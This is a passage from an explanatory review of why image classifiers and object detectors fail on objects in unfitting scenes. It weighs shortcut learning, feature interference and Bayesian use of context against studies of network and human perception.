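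They also used Waterbirds, a collection in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive in training, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on those pictures. The networks gave the background more weight than the statistics justified, which is evidence that sound inference from context does not fully explain the failures, at least in this collection.

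Hermann and colleagues also proved that availability creates a bias in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer but not in linear ones. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations. The cow classifier is linear and still favours the background. The likely reason for the difference is that grass and cows always appear together in that example, whereas the two features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes indicated different labels, which gives training a way to correct the balance between them.

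### How exceptions can rescue the object

Two papers from 2026 examine how many exceptions a network needs. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a two-layer network throughout training, without treating it as linear or training its layers separately. Each example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The rest are noise.

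At first the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially while the weight on the true feature barely changes, so the network soon follows the shortcut almost entirely. Its margin is then large and positive on ordinary examples and about equally large and negative on exceptions. Since ordinary examples make up nearly all the data and now produce almost no gradient, the weight on the true feature stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even after the network has trained on as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

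The proof requires λ, the fraction of exceptions, to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. For fixed λ, the evidence is limited to simulations and a simplified calculation for a single unit of the network. In that calculation, the shortcut stops growing once its margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 with 10% exceptions and 4.6 with 1%. The true feature keeps growing and eventually overtakes it. If the true feature starts at a strength of 0.01, the calculated wait is about 13 units of training time with 10% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%. In the simulations, some units specialised in the true feature and others in the shortcut, and the shortcut never disappeared completely.

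If this carries over to photographs, training on images of elephants in zoos and city streets should help a network recognise an elephant in a living room. These images are exceptions to the link between elephants and savannah, so they keep the gradient on the elephant's own features from vanishing. A training set might therefore reduce the failure even if it contains no indoor elephants.

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) tested the effect of exceptions on real images. They put coloured borders around small photographs in ten classes, assigned each class a colour, and varied how often the border matched the class. They measured accuracy on photographs without borders.

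| Share of training pictures with the right border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With no exceptions, accuracy was no better than guessing. With 5% exceptions, the network had learned a good deal about the objects, but the border still lowered its accuracy by about 20 points compared with the weakest shortcut.

Truong and Truong's explanation of when a network abandons a shortcut is less convincing. They propose that weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks a network's weights, gradually moves the network from shortcut solutions to solutions based on the object, which have smaller weights. But elsewhere in the paper they assume that the shortcut has the smaller weights. If their proposal were right, doubling the weight decay would have halved the delay before the network abandoned the shortcut, but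 this did not happen on the bordered photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the group the network classified worst stayed between about 7% and 9% at every setting, so the network never abandoned the background. The table is useful evidence about exceptions, but experiments on photographs do not yet support the proposed law about timing.

### Classifiers that model the whole picture

If networks learn shortcuts because the gradient fades once some feature predicts the label, then a training objective whose gradient doesn't fade should reduce the problem. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this with generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns how likely each label is, given the picture. A generative classifier instead learns how likely the picture is, given each label, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label. To do this, the network has to model the cow as well as the grass.

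The image experiments used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, the network learns to identify random noise added to a picture, given the picture's label. To classify a new picture, the program adds noise to it, tries each label in turn, and chooses the label with which the network identifies the noise most accurately.

The table compares this method with ordinary training on four image collections. All networks were trained from scratch. For Waterbirds and CelebA (celebrity faces), the harder test is accuracy on the group where the network does worst. For Camelyon (tissue slides), it is accuracy on slides from a new hospital. For FMoW (satellite images), it is accuracy on images from a later date, in the region where the network does worst.

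| Collection | Usual test, ordinary | Usual test, generative | Harder test, ordinary | Harder test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier did better on the harder test in all four cases, without any information about which correlations were spurious. Li and colleagues also checked other possible causes. Their diffusion model was about fifteen times the size of the smallest ordinary classifier, but making the ordinary classifiers larger did not help. On a collection of online comments, they also trained an ordinary classifier to predict the text as well as the label, and that did not help either.

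They measured the gradients directly only on the comments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from comments that fitted the spurious correlation quickly vanished, while in the generative classifier it rose slightly over training. This is what one would expect from the starvation account, but these experiments don't show that the same thing happened on the images.

The Waterbirds figure is the most impressive in the table but the hardest to interpret. The generative classifier was also much better on ordinary test pictures, and its results lay on the same trend line as those of the ordinary classifiers, so it may have done well on mismatched birds because it was a better classifier overall. CelebA is stronger evidence about shortcuts, since there the generative classifier was slightly worse on average but much better on the group with the lowest accuracy.

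In a simplified setting, Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones when the true feature looked much the same in every example of a class, and worse when it varied a lot. An elephant's appearance in a photograph, for example, varies considerably with the angle and with what is in front of it. Generative classifiers are also too slow to be practical for now, because they have to run the network several times for each possible label.

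### Failures that a background shortcut doesn't explain

A shortcut based on the room can't by itself explain why the detector found the elephant in some positions and missed it in others. The cow classifier, for instance, would give a cow on sand the same score wherever the cow stood.

The shortcut could still be part of the cause. If the surroundings lower the score for "elephant", the correct label may be only slightly ahead or behind, so a small change in the evidence from the animal can change the result. With weights of 3 for the background and 8 for the animal, the label changes when the animal input falls from 0.38 to 0.37. But something other than the shortcut has to make the animal input depend on position. Geirhos and colleagues list shifts of a few pixels among the failures of image classifiers and connect such failures with shortcuts in general terms, but they don't give a mechanism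 for the shifts. Their own example suggests that shortcuts don't provide one, because they note that the convolutional design of most image networks would have prevented the network from learning where the stars and moons were.

The effects of an added object on the detection of other objects are also hard to explain on this view. A detector that had learned which objects appear together might reasonably become less confident about a cup when an elephant is added. But adding another bird to a picture of birds should, if anything, strengthen the usual associations, and in Wang's test such additions disturbed detectors too.

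## The view that the network mixes an object with what surrounds it

Feature interference, the explanation Rosenfeld and colleagues preferred, can account for errors that come and go as an object moves around the same room. On this view, the network may have learned good features for an elephant but errs when it has to choose a label from a mix of the elephant's features and the couch's.

### How the features get mixed

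Detectors work with rectangular boxes, so a box around an elephant always contains some of the room. In a common design, the detector divides the box into a grid of cells and keeps the strongest response to each feature in each cell. Suppose a cat lies half behind a striped cushion. One cell might contain a response of 0.6 to a pointed ear and 0.9 to stripes. The detector passes both numbers on without recording that they came from different things, and a zebra's head could have produced the same pair.

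The features also carry information from outside the box. A feature in the first layer might depend on a square of 3 by 3 pixels. A second layer of the same kind combines neighbouring responses, so each of its features depends on 5 by 5 pixels. Networks also shrink the grid of responses, usually by half each time, and each halving doubles the width that later layers add to the square. After five halvings, one more layer adds 64 pixels. The area that can affect a feature is called its receptive field, and in the last layers it can cover much of the photograph. An elephant can therefore alter the features that the detector uses for a cup, even if it doesn't touch the cup's box. The clean-up of redundant boxes can then pass the change on to other objects.

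Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that this mixing can help when an object is small or partly hidden, because its surroundings may supply evidence that its own pixels don't. They objected that the detector mixes in the surroundings whether or not they help.

### A cat, a zebra and a dog

To demonstrate interference, the researchers took a picture of a partly visible cat that YOLOv3, a fast detector of the time, had labelled a zebra. They altered everything except the cat:

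| What the detector received | Label |
|---|---|
| The original picture | zebra |
| Everything outside the box blanked out | zebra |
| Everything except the cat blanked out, inside the box as well | cat |
| Random noise added outside the box | dog |

The detector gave the cat three different labels, although the cat's own pixels stayed the same. This proves that pixels that don't belong to an object can change its label, whether they lie inside or outside the box.

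One picture can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that ordinary surroundings outside the box do much harm. Blanking them out left the label at "zebra", so the original mistake didn't depend on them, and random noise is far stranger than a carpet or a wall. Blank pixels aren't neutral either, since they leave the cat with a hard artificial outline. YOLOv3's label comes from the features at a single position in its grid, so the demonstration is evidence about wide receptive fields and doesn't test pooling over a rectangle.

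A shortcut could also explain the first mistake. If something in the box resembled the usual surroundings of zebras, the detector could have learned to associate those surroundings with zebras. The last row is harder to explain that way, because random noise presumably didn't accompany dogs in the training pictures. A stronger test would put many cats in front of many backgrounds and compare the results for backgrounds that suggest another animal with the results for backgrounds that suggest nothing in particular.

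### Why a shift of a few pixels can matter

Mixing explains why the elephant's neighbours matter, but a network's answer can also change when the whole picture moves by one pixel, even though every object keeps the same neighbours. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace this to subsampling, in which a network shrinks its grid by keeping only some of the responses, such as every second one.

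A feature might respond only when an elephant's eye is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. If the network keeps only the responses at even-numbered positions, it detects the eye at position 10 but misses it at position 11. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the responses before discarding any. Pooling can do some of this blurring, so the problem is discarding responses without blurring them enough first.

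Blurring isn't a complete cure, as Azulay and Weiss show with a short numerical example. In the simpler version below, the blur leaves half of each number in place and moves a quarter to each side:

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one place | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Blur | 0 0 1 2 1 0 0 | 0 1 2 1 0 0 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Keep every second number | 0 1 1 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 2 and 2 |
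| Set numbers below 2 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 0 and 2 |

The totals match until the last step, which removes weak responses and here erases the feature from one row but keeps it in the other. Networks contain many steps of this kind.

The researchers tested six networks on 1,000 photographs. When they placed a shrunken photograph inside a larger frame and moved it by one pixel, the top label changed up to about 30% of the time. With ordinary crops, the reported rates were between 5% and 14%. Adding blur to the networks helped only partly. A network with no subsampling was perfectly stable, but it is practical only for very small pictures.

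They also found that sensitivity to small shifts depended strongly on how much a picture resembled the training set. In ImageNet, for example, nearly every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. The network had learned to ignore small shifts only in pictures similar to those it was trained on. This makes it harder to separate the effects of position from those of unfamiliarity. A picture of an elephant in a living room is untypical, which could make the detector more sensitive to exactly where the elephant stands.

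Newer networks are steadier when a picture shifts slightly. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures, with shifts like those from a slight turn of the camera. A random one-pixel shift changed its label for only 2.4% of pictures. Its features were less stable. For almost 40% of pictures, at least one such shift changed which other photograph of the same class had the most similar features. A system that uses these features for another purpose could therefore still be affected.

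Both studies moved whole pictures, whereas the elephant moved across a fixed room in steps of 10 pixels. Subsampling is therefore a plausible part of the reason the elephant sometimes goes undetected, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

### The binding problem and a second look

Psychologists and neuroscientists study a similar difficulty called the binding problem, which is how a visual system that registers colours, shapes and positions separately keeps track of which ones belong together. In an example from Quanta Magazine, people very briefly see a circle and a square, one red and the other blue. When asked for the colour of the square, they often give the colour of the circle. They have seen both colours and both shapes but combined them wrongly, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

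People can clear up the confusion by looking again at the square alone, but a network that works in a single pass can't. Tsotsos told the magazine that by its last layers, such a network has "everything connected to everything", so a feature anywhere can interfere with any output.

Tsotsos's theory of selective tuning describes how the brain might prevent this mixing. A first pass carries signals up through the layers of the visual system until one interpretation dominates. A second pass then travels back down from the winning response. At each layer, it suppresses the neighbours of the units that contributed to that response. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* describes this as inhibiting the parts of a receptive field that belong to the background. When signals travel up again, the features of the chosen object contain less of what surrounds it.

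The theory predicts that attending to one place should weaken vision just around it, and experiments support this. *Development of spatial suppression surrounding the focus of visual attention* (2018) describes a study in which Hopf and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains. The response to a target was markedly weaker when the target appeared right next to where people were attending. The theory fits less well when people attend to a colour instead of a place. *Attention to colors induces surround suppression at category boundaries* reports suppression in that case too, but suggests that a mechanism based on spatial layers would not easily explain it.

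There is evidence that human vision works this way, but the same mechanism may not repair a detector. *STNet* (2017) shows that engineers can build such a mechanism, as it adds top-down suppression to a convolutional network to locate objects. However, locating an object is a different task from naming one in an unlikely room.

### Predictions that separate interference from shortcuts

The two views can be hard to tell apart, because both can explain why a living room would make an elephant harder to recognise. Their predictions differ for a case in which every object had appeared equally often in every setting. The network would then have no shortcut to learn, but interference would remain because boxes would still contain bits of other objects. Interference should also depend on where an object is and what is next to it. Wang's results fit this prediction, since an added bird caused more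 errors when it was close to an existing object.

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) studied vision language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They found that interference depends on which features the objects share as well as on how many objects there are. They count sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. Each set is an opportunity for the model to combine a colour with the wrong shape. On this account, a grey couch should interfere more with recognising a grey elephant than a red couch would. This prediction would be easy to test with pasted objects, and it doesn't depend on how often elephants and couches appear together.

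### Blind spots in the street

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of position. They used an image generator to paint strange objects into photographs of streets, giving it up to four random dictionary words at a time and asking for a hybrid. They then ran four detectors that accept labels as text and one conventional detector on the images.

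With the prompt "object", the strongest detector, Grounding DINO, missed 25 of 179 real objects (14%) and 582 of 3,539 painted ones (16%). With the prompt "something on the street", it missed 54% of the painted ones.

The misses were concentrated in particular scenes. The researchers made four collections by painting different objects into the same photographs, and counted the misses in each scene. The counts from different collections had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the detector missed objects from one set in a scene, it nearly always missed objects from another set there too.

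In these collections, however, every object in a given scene was in the same place, so either the scene or the place could have been responsible. To separate the two, the researchers made 2,000 copies of each of several scenes, placing an object at a random point on the road in each copy. The misses clustered in particular areas. Grounding DINO reliably found objects elsewhere on the road in scenes where it had missed most of them at the original spot, and scenes that had seemed easy also had difficult areas. The clusters remained when every object was a robot. Mütze and colleagues concluded that location mattered more than the kind of object.

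This supports the prediction that position should matter. As with the elephant, rarity alone can't explain the misses. The clusters also cover whole regions, while subsampling alone would be more likely to produce scattered misses that appear and disappear over a few pixels. Something about each region's surroundings is therefore a better explanation.

There are other possible explanations besides interference. The painted area was always 100 by 130 pixels, so a robot far down the road would look enormous. The generator may also paint objects less distinctly in some places, and the detector may have learned from its training pictures that objects seldom appear in certain parts of a street. The areas where detection was difficult moved when the researchers changed the detector or the wording of the request. Changing the wording doesn't alter the picture, so the mixing of neighbouring image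 features can't be the whole cause. Nearly all the painted objects were unusual for a street, so the study mostly compared unusual objects with each other and doesn't show that a robot is as easy to detect as a car.

In one of their side experiments, they pasted plain white ovals onto the road, and Grounding DINO reported 175 of 179 as objects. Sharp edges can evidently make a detector more likely to report something, so they are not necessarily why the elephant went undetected, although they could still have made it harder to name.

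### Whether attention in transformers supplies the missing selection

Grounding DINO is a transformer, a kind of network built around an operation called attention. The name suggests that it might do what Tsotsos wanted. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and updates each patch with information from the others:

new information for patch i = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢₙvₙ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from patch j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives it. The weights come from a softmax over scores that measure how well the patches match, so they sum to 1. A patch of elephant could take nearly all its information from other patches of elephant and almost none from the couch. But the formula doesn't require this, and in the standard design every patch can receive information from the whole picture in the first layer.

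*Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023), which Tsotsos co-wrote, argues that self-attention groups patches that look alike, and that information still flows in only one direction. The researchers tested several families of transformers on pictures of simple shapes. In a standard model, the shapes received more attention than the background at first, but the difference shrank sharply in later layers. The researchers also used grids of 49 items in which one item had a different colour, size or orientation. People spot such an item almost at once, but in most of the models the attention maps highlighted it no more often than chance. These maps were averages over all of a layer's channels, so they could have missed a few channels that did pick it out. By contrast, *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*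 (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers encode which patches belong to the same object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) reports that this signal weakens with distance.

A model that deals with objects one at a time comes closer to taking a second look. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied vision language models that write down each object's coordinates before answering. In one of these models, attention concentrated on each object as the model wrote that object's coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates, so the pattern helped control what the model wrote.

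They then trained two versions of another model to look for a particular coloured letter among 50. One answered immediately, and the other pointed to the letters first. Both were almost perfect when the picture contained a single target, as in training. With several targets, which should make the search easier, only the version that pointed still did well. The researchers inferred that the immediate version had learned statistical regularities of the training pictures instead of how to search. If so, interference and shortcuts may be connected, because a network that can't separate objects in one pass is more likely to rely on whatever else predicts the answer.

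Pointing was less successful on photographs. Both versions of the model counted objects poorly, even for numbers they had seen in training, though the one that pointed did better with larger numbers. The method also requires training examples that list the position of every object, which is feasible for coloured letters but much harder for the full range of questions people ask about pictures.

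## The view that relying on context is sound, and that people do it too

Shortcuts and feature interference are both faults that a better network would not have. The third explanation is that a network should use an object's surroundings, because they carry information about what the object is. A large grey shape in a living room is usually a piece of furniture. On this view, relying on context works in nearly all scenes but occasionally makes a network miss an object, such as the elephant. People also rely on context, on this view, and make the same kind of mistake.

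### What Bayes' rule gives for an elephant in a living room

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let x be the appearance of an object and S the scene around it. Then

P(elephant | x, S) = P(x | elephant, S) × P(elephant | S) / P(x | S)

The same formula holds for "chair", and dividing one by the other removes P(x | S). If we also assume that an elephant looks the same wherever it stands, and a chair likewise, the result is

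P(elephant | x, S) / P(chair | x, S) = [P(x | elephant) / P(x | chair)] × [P(elephant | S) / P(chair | S)]

The first bracket is the evidence from the object's own pixels, and the second is the evidence from context, which is how common elephants are relative to chairs in living rooms.

Suppose an elephant is 10,000 times less likely than a chair in a living room, but the object's pixels are 1,000 times more likely if it is an elephant than if it is a chair. The odds of an elephant rather than a chair are then 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1. If the object must be one or the other, the probability of an elephant is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If the pixels are a million times more likely for an elephant, the odds are 100 and the probability is about 99%.

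| Pixel evidence, elephant to chair | Probability of an elephant if elephants are 10,000 times rarer | Probability of an elephant if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 9.1% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.0% | 99.9999% |

In ordinary living rooms, it is therefore right to answer "chair" when the evidence favors an elephant by 1,000 to 1, since about ten in eleven objects with that much evidence are chairs. A small, blurred or half-hidden object gives weak evidence, so the scene should often decide the label. A large elephant with its trunk and ears clearly visible should give evidence far stronger than a million to 1. If a network still labels it a chair, it has either given the context too much weight or extracted too little information from the animal's appearance.

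Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The pixels contribute ln(1,000) = 6.9 and the context contributes −ln(10,000) = −9.2, so the total is −2.3, which the two-label softmax formula converts to a confidence of 0.09. A classifier computes the same kind of sum when it adds up its weighted features. Letting grass or carpet contribute to the score for "elephant" is a mistake only if the contribution is the wrong size.

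The right size depends on where someone uses the network. The last column of the table applies if elephants and chairs are equally common, as they might be in a test that puts an elephant in every second room. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 should then give 99.9%, but a network that still uses the odds from its training pictures will give 9%. If we know the new context ratio, we can correct the network's odds by multiplying them by the new ratio and dividing by the old one: 0.1 × 1 / (1/10,000) = 1,000. The detector in the elephant experiment couldn't make this correction. It processed each picture separately, with fixed weights, so it couldn't use the fact that every altered picture of the living room contained an elephant.

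A finite training set will leave out some pairs of objects that can occur together. No picture in the COCO training set contains both a toaster and a giraffe, but this does not mean the pair is impossible. A context ratio of exactly zero would cancel any amount of evidence from the pixels, so a sound system has to assign some probability to pairs missing from its training data.

Bayes' rule also doesn't explain why the elephant's exact position mattered so much, because an elephant is almost equally likely to appear in two spots 10 pixels apart.

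Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, apply this reasoning to vision language models. They propose that a model relies mostly on context when the evidence from an object is weak, so it misses objects that don't suit the scene and reports absent ones that do. In their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office and reported a nonexistent ball on a baseball field. They also took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs and changed the object in each question to one for which the scene suggested the wrong answer. Four models answered 96% to 100% of the original questions correctly, but only about 56% to 60% of the new ones.

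Li and colleagues conclude that the context caused the drop, because the photographs were the same. But the questions were about different objects, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat. Context also usually suggests the right answer, but here it suggested the wrong one every time. Relying on context is a bad policy in such a test, even if it is a good one for ordinary photographs.

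### What people miss at a glance

Psychologists had been studying how people recognize objects in unfitting scenes for decades before the elephant experiment. In 1975, Stephen Palmer briefly showed people drawings of objects after a fitting scene, an unfitting scene or a blank field. According to Hatfield, Howard and colleagues (1977), a fitting scene increased the number of objects people named correctly, and an unfitting one reduced it.

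Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, placed the object in the scene. They listed five ways an object can violate its setting. A fire hydrant, for example, can float in the air, let the background show through it, stand in a kitchen, sit on top of a mailbox, or be larger than a building. Ninety-six students viewed 247 line drawings, most of which contained a violation. On each trial, the student read the name of an object, saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, then saw a dot where an object had been and said whether that object was the named one.

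The students missed 24.9% of the named objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that violated their setting. When they answered correctly, they took 31 milliseconds longer on average for a violation. The effect also held for large objects and for objects the students were looking at directly.

People may have missed these objects because they saw them less well or because they were reluctant to say "yes" to something implausible. Biederman and colleagues therefore calculated d′, which measures how well someone can tell whether an object is present, regardless of how readily they say "yes". Guessing gives a d′ of 0. After corrections for factors such as size and camouflage, d′ was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects in an unlikely scene, 1.24 for floating objects and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size.

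Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson disputed this calculation in 1998. Davenport's doctoral thesis, *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (2005), explains their objection. When the named object was absent, people said "yes" more often if it suited the scene, as a sofa suits a living room. Biederman and colleagues had averaged these false alarms with those for unsuitable objects, which made people appear better at detecting objects that fitted. Hollingworth and Henderson reproduced the advantage with the averaged figure, but it disappeared when they used the two rates separately. The advantage was also absent when people chose between two objects that either both suited the scene or both didn't.

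This is compatible with Bayes' rule, though it is a problem for the view that scenes change how clearly people see. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of finding a sofa in a living room should change which answer a person gives when the evidence is uncertain, and they can do so without changing the evidence.

Davenport and Mary Potter, whose 2004 experiments form a chapter of the thesis, avoided the problem by asking people to type the name of what they saw. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs and swapped them in pairs, so that one person might see a zebra on the African plains and another might see it in a living room. The objects were prominent, plausibly sized and resting on something. Twelve people saw each scene once for 80 milliseconds, and then a scrambled picture appeared to cut off further processing.

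Participants named 82% of the objects in fitting scenes and 68% in unfitting ones. A second group, asked to name the scenes instead, got 70% right with a fitting object and 54% with an unfitting one. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) describes a replication of the advantage for objects in fitting scenes. Davenport (2007) found that people also report objects more accurately beside related objects, whatever the background.

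The zebra in the living room is the closest human counterpart to the elephant, but people made a different kind of mistake. They made errors on roughly 54 of the 168 trials in which the object didn't fit the scene. Only one of these errors was the name of an object that belonged there, as "sofa" would be for the zebra. Many were blanks or vague answers. Part of this difference comes from the form of the answer, since a classifier with a closed list can't reply "some animal". Still, people who saw the object too briefly to identify it rarely guessed something the room suggested, whereas the detector apparently did so when it labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control.

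Davenport and Potter also found that people named 91% of objects on a plain white background, more than in either kind of scene. They suggested that an isolated object is easier to name because its outline is clear. Any background, fitting or not, makes an object harder to separate from its surroundings, and this effect is closer to interference than to a calculation of which objects are likely.

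Although fitting scenes help people in some experiments, *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* describes two online experiments with 300 people in which objects that suited their scene were harder to perceive. One measured how quickly people noticed a change, and the other measured how accurately they could tell objects apart without help from guessing. The proposed reason is that the brain devotes less processing to what it expects. Whether a fitting scene helps may therefore depend on the task, since it could help people name an object but make them less sensitive to its details.

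### Giant toothbrushes

If relying on context is sound, it should have a benefit as well as a drawback. *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence of both. Sixty students searched computer-generated scenes for objects such as a toothbrush or a parking meter. They had one second per scene and could move their eyes freely. The object was three to four times its proper size in a third of the scenes that contained it.

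People missed giant objects about 13 percentage points more often than normal-sized ones. Even when they looked straight at the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones. People found nearly all the targets when the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with the object, so size alone didn't cause the misses. The objects weren't hard to recognise either. In a separate test on a plain grey background, more than 80% of viewers could name 30 of the 42 objects, and the difference in misses was the same for those 30.

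Three detectors trained on COCO didn't have this weakness, since their confidence in the target didn't fall when it was enlarged, but they made errors that people avoided. One of them, Faster R-CNN, gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard was a mobile phone. The keyboard was near a hand, where a phone might well be, but it was five times as large as the hand. Sixty other people viewed ten photographs for a second each, five with a look-alike that Faster R-CNN had misidentified and five with the real object. They rarely mistook the look-alikes for the real object.

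Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people search for objects of a plausible size, which helps them dismiss look-alikes quickly but also makes them miss unusually large objects. They suggest that the brain treats likely size as a prior probability. Antonio Torralba and colleagues had proposed a similar role for likely location in 2006. For example, someone looking for a toothbrush looks towards the sink before recognising anything on it. Torralba had applied similar reasoning to machines in 2003, using the whole scene to prepare a detector for the objects the scene was likely to contain. Some later detectors used likely size in this way to reduce false detections.

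The comparison with the detectors is smaller than the title suggests. The researchers tested the detectors on 43 generated scenes, only 12 of which the students had also searched, and chose the five photographs of look-alikes to illustrate one detector's mistakes. Still, this is a clear case of people relying on context more than the networks did. The detectors had learned that phones are found near hands, but apparently not that a phone should be smaller than the hand holding it.

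People also adjusted to the test. The difference between normal and giant objects persisted for most of the 42 trials but shrank in the last seven. Giant objects are very rare in ordinary bathrooms but made up a third of the targets here, so a system that uses context soundly should rely less on size as the session goes on. The detectors had fixed weights, so they could not have adapted to such a change without further training.

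### People and networks on the same altered pictures

In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues compared people and networks more systematically. They used a 3D simulator of furnished apartments to lift objects into the air, move them to unlikely rooms or enlarge them, which avoided the sharp borders that pasting creates. The 15,773 test pictures covered 36 object classes. Online participants saw a box marking the object's position, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object.

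People's accuracy fell with each kind of violation. When small objects were both floating and in an unlikely place, people were much less accurate than when they saw such objects with no scene. CRTNet, a network that the researchers designed for the purpose, showed much the same pattern.

They also used a set of photographs with objects pasted into them, for which Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman had collected human answers in *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019). The table gives the percentage of objects that people and Faster R-CNN named correctly. Bomatter and colleagues adapted Faster R-CNN to receive the object's position. Sizes are in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb's width at arm's length is about 2 degrees.

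| Who named the object, and its size | Original scene | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Almost no scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 0.5–1° | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, 0.5–1° | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| People, 3.5–4.5° | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, 3.5–4.5° | 65.1 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 |
| People, 7–9° | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
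| Faster R-CNN, 7–9° | 71.5 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 64.6 |

The original scene helped people most when the object was small, as we would expect from Bayes' rule. For the smallest objects, their accuracy was 46 points higher with the original scene than with almost none of it, and for the largest it was 11 points higher.

The columns for pasted objects include the control that the elephant experiment lacked. Pasting the largest objects into a fitting scene lowered people's accuracy by 18 points, and using an unfitting scene instead lowered it by a further 12. Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by 7 points and then a further 9. For both people and the model, some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the pasting itself, which introduces flaws such as unnatural edges and wrong relative sizes.

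For objects of the middle size, people scored 27 points lower in an unfitting scene than in a fitting one, while Faster R-CNN scored only 14 points lower. But other networks were more vulnerable than people. For the largest objects, the score fell by 31 points for CATNet, which Zhang and colleagues had designed to use context, and by 21 for CRTNet. So there is no single answer to whether networks depend on context more than people do, even for the same pictures.

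CRTNet's design is an attempt to use context only when it is needed. The network makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together, estimates its confidence p in the first, and combines them:

final prediction = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object and scene)

Suppose the first prediction gives "elephant" 0.95, the second gives it 0.10, and p is 0.9. The result is 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865, so the living room has little effect. The network still lost 21 points on large objects, which shows that the scene sometimes had a larger effect, perhaps because p was too low or the crop around the object still contained some of the wrong scene.

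Bomatter and colleagues also measured how closely each network's accuracy followed people's across 12 combinations of context and size in the simulated apartments. The correlation was 0.89 for CRTNet, 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet. CRTNet's score is weak evidence that it uses context as people do, because a version that used only its prediction from the object also scored 0.89. Half of the combinations had larger objects than the other half, so a network could match the human pattern fairly well just by being less accurate on small objects. The researchers consider a completely fair comparison close to impossible, because people have decades of visual experience.

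Newer models have learned associations between objects and scenes that resemble people's. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig showed two models a single object on a grey background and asked which of eight kinds of scene it came from. The models were right 59% and 53% of the time, and did better with objects that were large, common in the scene and rarely found elsewhere. The same properties predict how well people do.

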